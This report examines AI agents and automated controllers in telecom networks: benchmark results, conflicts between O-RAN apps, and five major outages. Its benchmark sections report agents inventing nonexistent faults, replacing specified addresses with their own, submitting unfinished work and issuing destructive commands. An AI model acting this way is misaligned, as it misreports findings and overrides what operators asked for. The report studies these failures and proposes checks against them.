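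In early 2026, Deutsche Telekom reported that RAN Guardian had triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites that served about 130 events. Only five sites, fewer than 1%, reached peak load, and RAN Guardian adjusted them during the events.

The company's figures for time saved vary. At launch, it said work that had taken about an hour now took a few minutes. A few months later, it said the time had fallen from hours to about a minute. Neither announcement explains how the company measured this or compares customers' service with and without the agent, which would help show whether the faster adjustments were right.

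It is also unclear how much RAN Guardian may do alone. At launch, Deutsche Telekom said the agent autonomously implements corrective actions. In October 2026, the company described it as helping network management implement them (Deutsche Telekom, 2026). Tomás reported that month that the company still required human approval for critical changes (*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, 2026). These accounts are compatible if the agent makes minor changes alone and people approve critical ones, but none of them lists which changes count as critical.

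A planned successor, MINDR, would extend the approach from the radio network to the core and the links between them. Deutsche Telekom expected the first production releases later in 2026. Diagnosing faults across all three is a broader task than preparing for a crowd, so RAN Guardian's record is limited evidence of how well MINDR will work.

### Agents at Alibaba, Meta and ByteDance

Large cloud and internet companies use agents to diagnose faults in their own networks, and Wang and colleagues summarise three of these systems. Alibaba Cloud's BiAn uses telemetry and records of past incidents to identify the faulty device in a wide-area network. ByteDance's NetAssistant is a conversational aid for on-call engineers in its data centres. Meta's Confucius has a wider role and uses several agents to manage the network according to engineers' stated goals.

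BiAn identified the faulty device correctly in 95.5% of 357 incidents, so it was wrong in about 16. At the 200 incidents a week that Wang and colleagues give for large providers, the same accuracy would mean about nine misidentified devices a week. Engineers can tolerate this if they check BiAn's answer before acting. A program that automatically switched off the suspected device would need much better accuracy or a way to detect its errors.

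Wang and colleagues present BiAn and NetAssistant as aids to engineers, and do not say which changes Confucius may make without approval. They report no accuracy figures or time savings for NetAssistant or Confucius. They note that the companies tested all three systems on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or compare the designs.

### Four public benchmarks

Public benchmarks allow such comparisons because anyone can run a new agent on the same faults. NIKA (Wang et al.) and FaulT-Bench test diagnosis, while NetConfArena and *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) focus on configuration. All four use emulated networks.

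| Benchmark | Task | Size of the test | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIKA | Find a fault without a user's ticket | 150 incidents, two runs per model | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS 20B |
| FaulT-Bench | Diagnose from a ticket that may be wrong | 200 scenarios, three runs per agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (in two agents), GPT-5 |
| NetConfArena | Change routers to meet a stated goal | 480 tasks, 3,840 runs | Qwen3 8B and 32B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro |
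| NetAgentBench | Configure or repair routing | 5 tasks, 300 runs | GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Qwen3-Coder-30B, Qwen3-Coder-Next |

None of the four papers includes results for the stronger models released since, so the scores reported probably understate what the best agents can do now. The ways the agents failed may stay relevant for longer, because some of the failures had little to do with knowledge of networks.

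### Finding real faults

NIKA tests an agent on three increasingly difficult questions: whether the network has a fault, which device and component are responsible, and what the cause is. GPT-5 was right 89.0% of the time on the first, 68.7% on the second and 55.3% on the third. GPT-5-mini was right 74%, 36% and 22% of the time.

The detection score is weak evidence of skill because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, every NIKA incident contains a fault, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The other two scores are better evidence, and GPT-5's depended heavily on the kind of fault. It located 97% of link failures but only 58% of faults in which traffic or software overloaded some resource. In the overload cases, Wang and colleagues found that it tended to stop at a vague diagnosis, such as an unstable link, even when error counters and queues pointed to a more specific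 one.

Wang and colleagues compared networks averaging 11, 27 and 101 devices. In larger networks, the agents detected faults about as well but were worse at finding the faulty device and the cause. Operators' networks have thousands of devices or more, so an agent may need other software to narrow the search first.

In FaulT-Bench, the agent starts from a user's ticket. Another language model assigns the main score, from 0 to 1, with 70% of the weight on the correct diagnosis and 30% on the explanation. When the ticket accurately described a real fault, the three agents scored between 0.91 and 0.94. Accurate tickets may partly explain these results because they narrow the search, although the two benchmarks also use different faults and scoring.

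Misleading tickets did surprisingly little harm when there was a real fault to find. The average score was 0.96 when the ticket blamed the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. A stopped program or missing route leaves evidence that the agent can observe directly, and the agent gave that evidence more weight than the user's mistaken theory.

### Inventing faults in healthy networks

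Agents performed worse when the network was healthy. In 72 of the FaulT-Bench scenarios, a user complains of a fault that does not exist, and the correct answer is that nothing is wrong. In one, the user reports that a gateway drops out for a few seconds at random, although tests show no packet loss.

SADE, an agent that gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of troubleshooting playbooks, reported a fault in 24% of the runs it answered. The GPT-5 agent did so in 16%, and Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running Sonnet 4.6 without the playbooks, in 11%. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the playbooks gave SADE more things to blame. SADE also scored slightly lower than Claude Code on the benchmark's real faults, so the playbooks did not help there either.

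The wording of the ticket strongly affected how often the agents invented a fault. Tseng and colleagues rewrote each false complaint in five styles. When a confident user wrongly named a definite cause, the agents invented a fault in 16% of answered runs, about the same as with the original tickets. The rate rose to 35% when the user was unsure of the cause, and to 47% when the ticket also lacked addresses and device names. A vague complaint is harder to reject because it contains no definite claim for the agent to test.

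Claude Code had the fewest false alarms on the original tickets and the most on the vaguest ones. On the vaguest tickets, it ran out of turns before answering in 49% of runs and reported a nonexistent fault in 74% of the rest, so only about 13% of runs reached the correct conclusion. SADE was steadier, with false alarms in 34% of answered runs.

If most of the alerts an agent investigates are harmless, even a modest false-alarm rate can lead engineers to spend most of their time trying to repair equipment that works. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts, of which 50 reflect real faults, and diagnoses all 50 correctly. If it wrongly reports a fault in 11% of the other 950, it adds about 105 false reports, so about two thirds of its reports are wrong.

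### Changing configurations

NetConfArena tests whether an agent can make a network behave as requested. Liu and colleagues built 96 types of task from vendor manuals, public tutorials and practice labs, and made five variants of each with different addresses and other details. The agent has 20 turns. On each turn, it can read configurations, apply changes, run diagnostic commands, wait or submit. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves, so any set of commands that achieves the goal can pass.

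The best of the eight settings was DeepSeek-V4-Pro without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at greater length before acting. It passed 96.1% of checks on average but completed only 85.2% of tasks. The completion rate is more useful to an operator, because a routing change that meets most of its requirements can still cut off customers.

The 85.2% includes the 73.1% of runs in which the agent submitted correct work and the 12.1% in which the network passed every test but the agent ran out of turns before submitting. The agent submitted incorrect work in another 3.3% of runs, so about 4% of its submissions were wrong. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, 83% of submissions were wrong.

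An operator usually needs many changes. If each task had an independent 85.2% chance of success, the chance of completing ten in a row would be about 20% (0.852¹⁰).

The outcomes are probably not independent, however, because an agent that fails one variant of a task may fail all five for the same reason. The chance that ten tasks all succeed therefore depends on how similar they are. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 85.2% of task types and always fails on the others. If the ten tasks are of randomly chosen types, the chance that all succeed is still only about 20%. But if the operator makes the same type of change at ten sites, the chance is 85.2%, because either all ten succeed or all ten fail.

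Mistakes can also accumulate, which would push the figure below 20%. Each NetConfArena task starts from a fresh network, but in a live network, a mistake in the second change may still be there when the agent starts on the tenth.

The tests may also miss some mistakes, because they check only for the requested behaviour and for side effects that the request explicitly forbids. A change could pass while breaking a connection that nobody mentioned. The tasks use small networks and leave out rollback and networks that mix equipment from different vendors.

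Twabi and colleagues report much lower success rates in NetAgentBench, where GPT-5 did best, succeeding in 24.0% of runs. The other three models succeeded in 5.3% to 12.0%. GPT-5 completed a basic routing task on four routers 60% of the time, but its success rate was only 13.3% on intermediate tasks and 16.7% on expert tasks. The intermediate tasks used OSPF, a routing protocol that has to be set up in order, starting with addresses, so an early mistake can spoil every later step.

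These percentages are rough because they come from only five tasks. The paper reports 25 repetitions per task, but 75 runs per model across five tasks is 15 per task. GPT-5's results also depend heavily on the test, since it scored 0.94 on FaulT-Bench's accurately reported faults. Operators should test an agent on the kinds of task they would give it before relying on a published score.

NetAgentBench also applies each successful set of commands a second time, because automation may reapply a configuration to correct unwanted changes. In one example, the commands first stop a router from contacting neighbours on any connection, then allow it on one. This works on a new router, but on one already in use, the first command can briefly break an existing connection before the second runs.

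### Why agents fail

Some failures come from a lack of knowledge. In one NetConfArena task, an agent had to combine several routes into one under RIP, an old routing protocol. RIP has a specific command for this, but the agent used a workaround from other protocols and disturbed settings that the task required. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes.

An agent can also change parameters it was given. One task specified link addresses beginning with 192.168, but the agent replaced them with its own, beginning with 10. The new configuration was internally consistent but did not meet the request. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may fall back on familiar patterns from their training data. They propose that the surrounding program check each action before running it and block any that overwrites a specified value. Such errors are one reason to separate proposing a change from carrying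 it out.

Agents also stop too early. With thinking turned on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted 7.9% of its tasks without trying any change, and its completion rate fell from 85.2% to 73.8%. Before some of these early submissions, it had written several actions in one turn, although the program accepted only one, and after the error message it submitted the task instead of trying again. The weakness is partly in the interface, and a program could catch these submissions by rejecting any made before the first change.

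Other agents kept working without making progress. One repeatedly checked the connections between routers but never finished setting them up. Twabi and colleagues call such behaviour a "meltdown". They also use the term for repeating the same command four times in a row, issuing several destructive commands close together, or submitting very incomplete work. GPT-5 had the highest meltdown rate, 38.7%, partly because it made longer and more ambitious attempts. Llama 3.3 had the lowest, 21.3%, but its runs averaged fewer than four turns, so most ended before it could get stuck.

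When agents in FaulT-Bench failed to conclude that nothing was wrong, they had usually disproved the user's complaint and then kept looking until they found a harmless feature of the network to blame. Tseng and colleagues argue that agents lack a criterion for deciding that no fault exists. People find this decision hard too, because one observation can confirm a fault but no number of successful pings can rule out an intermittent one.

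An operator could set the criterion itself. For example, it could tell the agent to test for the reported symptom a fixed number of times, compare the results with a record of normal behaviour, and report that it found no current fault if they match. A person could then decide whether to keep watching. The agent would miss some intermittent faults, but it should be less likely to report one that does not exist.

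### Are agents better than overloaded staff?

Engineers did not attempt the tasks in any of the four benchmarks, so the benchmarks cannot show whether agents make more mistakes than people do. Wang and colleagues also give no figure for how Alibaba's engineers would have done on BiAn's 357 incidents. Deutsche Telekom's before-and-after times come closest to a direct comparison, but they measure only speed.

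An imperfect agent may still be worth using. At a busy provider, a ticket may wait hours for an engineer, while an agent can start immediately, at any hour. In FaulT-Bench, the average cost of a run that produced an answer ranged from $0.12 to $0.45 across agents.

An agent can save an engineer time even if most of its diagnoses are wrong. Suppose the engineer needs 60 minutes to diagnose a fault but only 10 to check an agent's diagnosis. If the agent is right 55% of the time, about GPT-5's rate on NIKA, the engineer spends 10 minutes checking every diagnosis and another 60 on the 45% that are wrong, for an average of 37 minutes per fault. Under these assumptions, the agent saves time whenever it is right in more than one case in six.

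This calculation assumes that an engineer can recognise a wrong diagnosis quickly, which may be too optimistic. FaulT-Bench also scored how well the evidence supported each agent's reasoning. On healthy networks, SADE had the highest reasoning score of the three agents but also reported the most nonexistent faults. Careful, well-supported reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. An engineer with many other tickets might accept a wrong diagnosis because it is well argued, and any benefit would then depend on how the operator handles approval and staffing.

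The case for agents that change the network themselves is weaker than for agents that only diagnose faults, partly because a wrong change can disconnect customers before anyone has checked it, while a wrong diagnosis may waste ten minutes. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 sources on agents in networks and cloud services. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations or run a closed loop.

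## When several controllers act on one network

Controllers with separate goals can work against each other, and the risk is likely to grow as operators install more of them. In March 2026, Nokia and Ericsson agreed to offer their rApps, the programs that run on O-RAN's slower controller, on each other's platforms, according to ETN's *Nokia ja Ericsson tiivistävät yhteistyötä autonomisissa verkoissa*. Programs from rival suppliers could then adjust the same base stations.

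### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) sets out the three types of conflict in the O-RAN specifications.

In a **direct conflict**, two apps set the same parameter to different values. For example, one app gives more radio blocks to a slice (a share of a cell's capacity reserved for one class of service) to raise data rates, while another takes blocks away from it to save energy. These conflicts are the easiest to detect because both commands change the same parameter.

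In an **indirect conflict**, the apps change different parameters that affect the same part of the network's operation. For example, one app might tilt an antenna while another changes a handover threshold, and both changes shift the boundary between two cells.

In an **implicit conflict**, apps with different goals interfere with each other in a way that is not obvious from their settings. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) gives energy saving and load balancing as an example. A load balancer might steer users towards a quiet cell while an energy app reduces that cell's capacity.

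Papers distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts in different ways. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) separates them by whether the apps optimize the same performance measure, while *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) separates them by whether anyone can observe the dependency. This makes it hard to compare counts of each type across papers.

### How two sensible rules can produce a cycle

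Suppose two cells of equal capacity cover the same area, and each carries 30% load. An energy controller switches one off when both are below 35%. Its users move to the other cell, whose load rises to 60%. A load balancer with a limit of 50% then switches the first cell back on, both cells return to 30%, and the energy controller switches one off again. If each change triggers the next after five minutes, a cell switches on or off 12 times an hour, and users have to change cells each time.

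The two thresholds are incompatible because switching one cell off doubles the load on the other, so any load between 25% and 35% starts the cycle. Lowering the energy controller's threshold to 25% stops the cycle, but both cells then stay on at 30% load and the operator saves no energy. Raising the load balancer's limit to 70% also works, but users get slower service. If a cell can carry 100 megabits per second and a user's speed is roughly the unused capacity, then at 30% load the speed falls from 70 to 40 megabits per second.

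A delay is less reliable. If a woken cell must stay on for two hours, the cycle slows, but stops only if traffic has left the 25–35% range by then. Delays are better at filtering out short bursts. The energy rApp in *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) averages its measurements over 15 minutes for this reason, and the paper reports no rapid reversals.

Waiting to switch off a single cell wastes little energy. *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) found that 64 cells in a real 4G and 5G area could have stayed off for a whole week, saving 5.7 megawatt-hours. That is about half a kilowatt-hour per cell per hour, so a needless two-hour wait wastes about one kilowatt-hour. A delay before waking a cell could matter more, because users get slow service until it wakes.

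Kryszkiewicz, Kułacz and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps*, combine both methods. A fast app uses separate thresholds for switching cells off and on, and a timer blocks further switching of a cell and its neighbours after each change. A slower app adjusts the thresholds so that the share of users who get less speed than they request stays near a target. The team simulated 60 cells using Deutsche Telekom's site and traffic data. Letting the share of underserved users rise from 9.3% to 13.1% cut power use by about 28%, and the operator still has to decide whether that trade is a good one.

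### What experiments have measured

PACIFISTA tested a throughput app and an energy app on a radio emulator, where both set the number of radio blocks for the same slice. The throughput app alone delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second. With both apps running, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput fell by about half and the slice used more blocks than under the energy app alone, so neither app achieved its goal.

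In the paper's separate comparison against one reference app, losses were 16% for an app with similar aims and 32% for one with opposing aims. All these apps drew their allocations at random around fixed averages. An app that responded to demand would request fewer blocks when traffic was light, so it might conflict less.

*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) used real phones and radio transmission. One app gave a priority slice more capacity as more phones joined it, while another split capacity evenly between two slices. With one phone on each slice, both apps chose the same split. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first app's formula gave that slice 58% of the capacity, while the second still gave it 50%. Each app ran every ten seconds, and in one test a phone's data rate repeatedly swung by more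 than a factor of two.

Over ten runs, the standard deviation of a phone's data rate averaged 2.96 megabits per second. In ten more runs, a rule that always rejected the second app's conflicting commands cut this by 78%, to 0.65. The average rate also rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but individual runs averaged anywhere from 10.7 to 17.6, so that gain could be due to chance.

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts in 17 minutes on a testbed with five phones. These counts mostly reflect the design of the test. One app guaranteed 40% of the cell to a phone in each of three slices, or 120% in total. Another app set each slice's share, which could never exceed 39%. The detector therefore found three direct conflicts and one indirect conflict each time it logged the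 guarantees.

The 11 implicit conflicts were repeated changes that a single app made to a slice's share. The test shows that a detector can catch contradictory commands on real equipment, but not how often they would occur in an operator's network or how much they would harm service.

### Remedies and where they break

An operator can avoid conflicts by not running conflicting apps together. PACIFISTA tests each app alone and gives every pair a conflict severity score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a tolerance of 0.25 allowed one app to run alongside only one of four others, while a tolerance of 0.5 allowed three. Strict limits can exclude useful combinations, since a throughput app and an energy app may select similar settings when demand is low.

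A priority rule like the one Sultana and colleagues tested is quick, but it sets aside one of the operator's goals while the conflict lasts. It also depends on detecting the conflict. In the two-cell example, the commands arrive minutes apart and each makes sense when it is sent, so a check that compares only simultaneous commands would let them all through. Monitoring performance can reveal less obvious conflicts, but *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* points out that threshold alarms go off only after the harm has begun.

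*Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) presents a framework designed to handle all three types of conflict. In simulation, the framework significantly improved network performance but slightly reduced reliability.

**A shared objective.** An operator could put all its goals on one scale, for example by deciding how much speed it would give up to save a kilowatt-hour. Software could then choose the combination of actions with the best total score. This requires accurate forecasts of how each action will affect every goal, and the number of possible combinations makes the search difficult. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues simulated an area with 45 cells that could be switched off, which gives about 35 trillion on/off combinations.

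Their paired apps avoid that search by working toward one goal at two speeds. However, they expect each pair to come from one supplier, because O-RAN gives apps no way to interpret each other's goals. That would weaken one of the main reasons for opening the controllers to outside companies.

**Predicting the conflict.** When two apps write the same setting, the latest command applies, so an app that acts more often has more influence. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, use this to forecast the combined result from separate tests of each app. They weight each app's results by

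(1/τ) ÷ (sum of 1/τ over all the apps),

where τ is the time between its actions. An app that acts every 2 seconds gets five sixths of the weight against one that acts every 10 seconds. On an emulator with three phones, the predicted throughput was close to the measured throughput at all three combinations of timings. The forecast of allocated blocks was less accurate, especially when the energy app acted five times as often as the throughput app.

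Two apps that act equally often may not have equal influence. If both act once a second, but one always acts just after the other, the later app overwrites the earlier one's command almost immediately.

The method also assumes that each app behaves much as it did when tested alone. In the two-cell example, a load balancer tested alone at 30% load would never act, so the forecast would miss the cycle.

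**Learned coordination.** Apps that train together can learn to allow for each other's actions. The PACIFISTA paper notes that this is difficult when competing suppliers train their apps separately. Apps that keep learning after deployment also change the conditions under which the others learned.

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) instead distinguishes conflicts that usually resolve themselves from those that repeatedly cause damage. This could avoid needless intervention, but an operator would have to let some conflicts run to find out which are harmless.

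Most of these experiments concern xApps, which run on the faster controller. The first technical report on conflicts, listed in O-RAN Alliance's *74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024*, covers only xApps. A later study, listed in O-RAN Alliance's *60 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2025*, considers conflicts between the policies the slower controller sends to the faster one. Operators such as Verizon are already deploying rApps, which run on the slower controller, so the research does not fully match what is being deployed.

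### Dependency-aware assurance

A decision can be right when a controller makes it and wrong a minute later. Belter and Głąbowski propose to deal with this by placing a layer of software, which they call dependency-aware runtime assurance, between the controllers and the network. It would record three things about each decision: the action, the assumptions behind it, and its dependencies, such as the equipment and other controllers it relies on. A decision remains valid at time *t* only if

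the network's state at *t* satisfies the assumptions, and the dependencies at *t* are still close to those recorded.

When another controller changes something a decision depends on, the layer checks the decision again.

Their telecom use case has an energy controller, a capacity controller that forecasts traffic, and a service controller that monitors quality. Traffic is low, so the energy controller proposes switching off a carrier, one of the site's radio channels. It assumes that traffic will stay low, that the remaining capacity will be enough, and that no other controller needs the carrier. The layer approves the decision.

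Before the carrier switches off, the capacity controller forecasts a rise in demand and requests more resources. The layer rechecks the energy decision and finds it no longer valid. In this example, the operator has ranked capacity above energy saving, so the layer reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off. If it could not reduce the power, it could delay or reject the shutdown. If the carrier were already off, the layer could switch it back on, provided it had stored a way to reverse the change. The service controller takes no action, so the conflict involves only two of the three controllers.

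Many learned controllers cannot list their assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest compiling the list from operators' rules, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, estimates of which inputs mattered, and the controller's past results.

The layer could cause trouble by applying the snapshot too literally. In the two-cell example, the snapshot would record a load of 30% on each cell. Switching one off raises the load on the other to 60%, so the recorded conditions would no longer hold. If the layer then reversed the action, it would recreate the cycle it was supposed to prevent. It would have to distinguish the expected effects of a decision from changes with other causes.

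Checks also take time. If an xApp has 100 milliseconds per cycle and needs 60 to decide and 20 to apply the result, only 20 remain for checks. Belter and Głąbowski suggest making only simple checks before a fast action and doing deeper analysis in parallel. If time runs out during a conflict, the layer would reject the lower-priority action.

The layer has not been built, and the use case is illustrative. The layer's speed, the share of important assumptions it would miss, and the number of harmless actions it would block are untested. The proposal also leaves open what to do when two controllers are equally important.

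### Conflicts between companies

A coordinator needs authority over the controllers it manages. *COMIX* (2025) notes that apps on separate controllers can conflict when those controllers run neighbouring parts of a radio network. An operator can connect its own controllers but cannot overrule another company's.

Suppose an internet provider and a video company both send traffic over the same two links. The northern link carries 9 gigabits per second and the southern one carries 5. Each company's controller shifts 2 gigabits per second to the southern link, which would balance the links at 7 each if only one controller acted. Because both act at once, the northern link ends up with 5 and the southern one with 9. Both controllers then shift 2 back, and the cycle repeats.

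Smaller steps can stop it without a coordinator. If each controller corrects only half the imbalance, each moves 1 gigabit and the links settle at 7. More generally, if *n* controllers each correct a fraction *f* of the imbalance at the same time, every round multiplies it by

1 − *nf*.

When *n* controllers each correct a fraction *f* of the same imbalance at once, the imbalance shrinks only if *nf* is less than 2. With four controllers, each must correct less than half. A company that does not know how many others are reacting has to make small corrections, so it will respond slowly when nobody else acts.

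Companies could agree on limits such as a maximum step size or a minimum delay, much as conventional congestion control relies on senders following compatible rules. Extending dependency-aware assurance across companies would be harder, because each would have to disclose its capacity and plans, which it may want to keep private.

Aira Technologies (2026) announced an industry demonstration of conflict management in June, with support from nine operators. The announcement describes conflicts between autonomous functions in different layers and domains, but not conflicts between companies, and gives no measured results.

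## How automated control spreads errors into outages

Most conflicts between controllers make service worse in a few cells or on a few links. But a mistake in a system the whole network shares can disconnect every customer within minutes, as five large outages between 2021 and 2025 show. Published accounts of these outages describe human error and conventional automation, and do not trace any of them to a learned controller's decision. However, a learned controller would depend on the same kinds of shared systems, safety checks and repair tools.

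### Meta: a safety check with a bug

On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) were doing routine maintenance on the backbone that connects its data centres. Someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone (Facebook, 2021). An audit program should have stopped the command, but the program had a bug.

An automatic rule then took the company off the internet. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, used the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell other networks how to reach them. According to Communications of the ACM, these servers withdrew their announcements when they could not reach the data centres. Such a rule makes sense when one site fails, because users can still reach a DNS server elsewhere. This time every site lost contact and withdrew its announcements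 at once, so nobody outside could find the servers, although they were still running.

*The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites Cloudflare's observations from outside the network, which show a burst of BGP changes at about 15:40 UTC and no routes to key DNS servers by 15:58. It also cites a Reuters figure of 3.5 billion users affected, which is probably everyone who used the company's apps, not the number who tried to connect. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that the outage lasted about six hours and also disrupted the internal tools Meta's staff used every day.

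None of these accounts mentions machine learning. Some uncertainty remains about whether it was involved, because the company has not identified the command or the bug and had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool.

### Rogers: a risk rating that fell too soon

Early on 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, home internet and landline services for 26 hours. The outage affected more than 12 million customers. Emergency calls and some electronic payments also failed.

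According to Xona Partners' independent review, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases and had first rated the whole project as high risk. After the early phases went well, a risk assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to "Low", so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval.

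In that phase, staff deleted a filter from one group of routers to tidy up their configuration. The filter had limited the routing information that these routers passed to the core. Without it, the core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. Rogers had not limited how much routing information the core routers would accept.

The algorithm had relied on the success of earlier phases, which was weak evidence of what removing this filter would do, because that step was new. The safety shield that gives a learned antenna controller more control after each good round of training has a similar weakness, since good results under familiar conditions may not carry over to new ones.

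Repairs were slow because Rogers had built its management network on top of the core. When the core failed, remote staff could not reach the routers and had to travel to them. Many also relied on Rogers for phone service, so the company sent out SIM cards from other operators. Staff could not get the error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, any of which might have caused the failure. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

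Xona Partners does not describe the risk algorithm as using machine learning, and a simple rule could lower a risk rating after a run of successes. The review found no flaw in the core network's design, which was typical of large operators. But mobile and fixed services shared one core, so a single failure stopped both.

### AT&T: a protective response that disconnected everyone

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a new piece of equipment to the company's US mobile network. Three minutes later, voice calls and 5G data stopped working nationwide.

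The US Federal Communications Commission's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) explains that one employee had misconfigured the equipment and another had loaded the change onto the network. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did, and nothing prevented an unreviewed change from going live. Other equipment then passed the error further into the network. To contain it, the network automatically entered "protect mode", which disconnected every device.

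Staff took nearly two hours to reverse the change. The more than 125 million devices that had lost service then all tried to reconnect at once. Registering that many in an hour would require almost 35,000 registrations a second. The protective response had worked as designed, but AT&T had not prepared for the recovery. Its systems could not keep up, and full service took at least 12 hours to return.

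The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to 911. A phone without normal service can often still make emergency calls through any nearby network. This worked for AT&T customers whose phones had connected to another company's tower, but not for those whose phones were still connected to AT&T's.

The FCC attributes the outage to human error, missing safeguards and poor preparation. Its account includes an automatic shutdown, but no machine learning.

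### Amazon: a check that went out of date

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 October 2025, an error in its DNS automation made its DynamoDB database service unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two conventional programs. A Planner regularly produces a new plan for distributing traffic among servers, and three copies of an Enactor independently apply the plans. In the explanation of the error that follows, "plan 100" stands for an older plan and "plan 120" for a much newer one.

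1. One Enactor checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in use. It started to apply plan 100 but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced newer plans, and a second Enactor applied plan 120 everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began deleting plans much older than 120. At the same moment, the first one reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote plan 120 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
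4. The second Enactor then deleted plan 100, which was now in use. This removed every server address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system unable to apply any further plan.

This is a real example of the out-of-date decisions that Belter and Głąbowski want their assurance layer to catch. Rechecking the plan's age at the moment of each update might have prevented the error.

Engineers identified the DNS problem within an hour and had manually repaired it by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts expired before they finished, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers needed another three hours to get the system working again.

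The backlog caused a third problem. New servers went into use before their network settings arrived, so they sometimes failed automatic health checks even though the equipment was sound. An automatic response removed capacity from service when a check failed, returned it when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again, much like the two-cell cycle in the previous section. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off this response.

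The event lasted about 14.5 hours. AWS gives no number of people affected, but heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure disrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and made the messaging service Signal unavailable for hours. Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Nothing in AWS's description suggests that either program had learned its behaviour from data.

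### Cloudflare: a bad file for a learned model

Of these outages, Cloudflare's had the cause most closely related to machine learning. Cloudflare delivers and protects websites for other companies, and one of its models scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists the features it uses. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines.

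Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions. After the change, the query that produced the file listing the machine learning model's features returned duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features and the software had room for 200, but the new file contained more than 200. Loading the file caused a crash on machines with the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

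The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots could have turned away many real visitors. This kind of failure may be harder to notice than a crash because the software still produces a plausible number.

Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so at first some of the files were good and others bad. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, which made staff suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate systems, also went down by coincidence. Engineers restored an earlier file about three hours into the outage, and all services were back to normal by 17:06 UTC, nearly six hours after it began. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, also found errors inside the servers and no sign of a connectivity problem. Cloudflare did not estimate how many people the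 outage affected.

The software that loaded the model's input caused the outage, not the model's decisions. Cloudflare sent out new files quickly because bots change their tactics quickly, so the bad file soon reached every machine. Any operator that frequently updates a learned controller across its network would create a similar way for errors to spread.

### Fewer errors can still mean larger outages

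Automation can make errors less common while increasing the damage each one does. Suppose a network has 100 routers, each serving 10,000 people. Engineers change the routers one at a time, with a 1% chance of a mistake on each. A mistake cuts off one router's users for an hour. The expected loss from changing all the routers is

100 × 0.01 × 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 user-hours.

Now suppose a program makes the same change on every router at once, with only a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all 1 million people lose service for six hours. The expected loss is

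0.001 × 1,000,000 × 6 = 6,000 user-hours.

Automation reduces the average loss by 40%, but its one bad outcome is a loss of 6 million user-hours. If the repair takes 12 hours instead because the engineers have lost their tools, automation's average loss is also higher than that of manual changes. Changing a few routers first would limit the damage from a bad change.

A learned controller that works across many sites could present the same trade-off. For example, a flaw in Ericsson's shared link adaptation policy could appear in many cells at once.

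The harm a flaw does depends on what the controller can change. A flaw in link adaptation can slow downloads but cannot withdraw an internet route. A language-model agent with permission to edit router configurations could delete a filter, as Rogers staff did. Tests like those in NetConfArena might miss the mistake. An agent that reached the routers through the network it was repairing would also lose access when that network failed.

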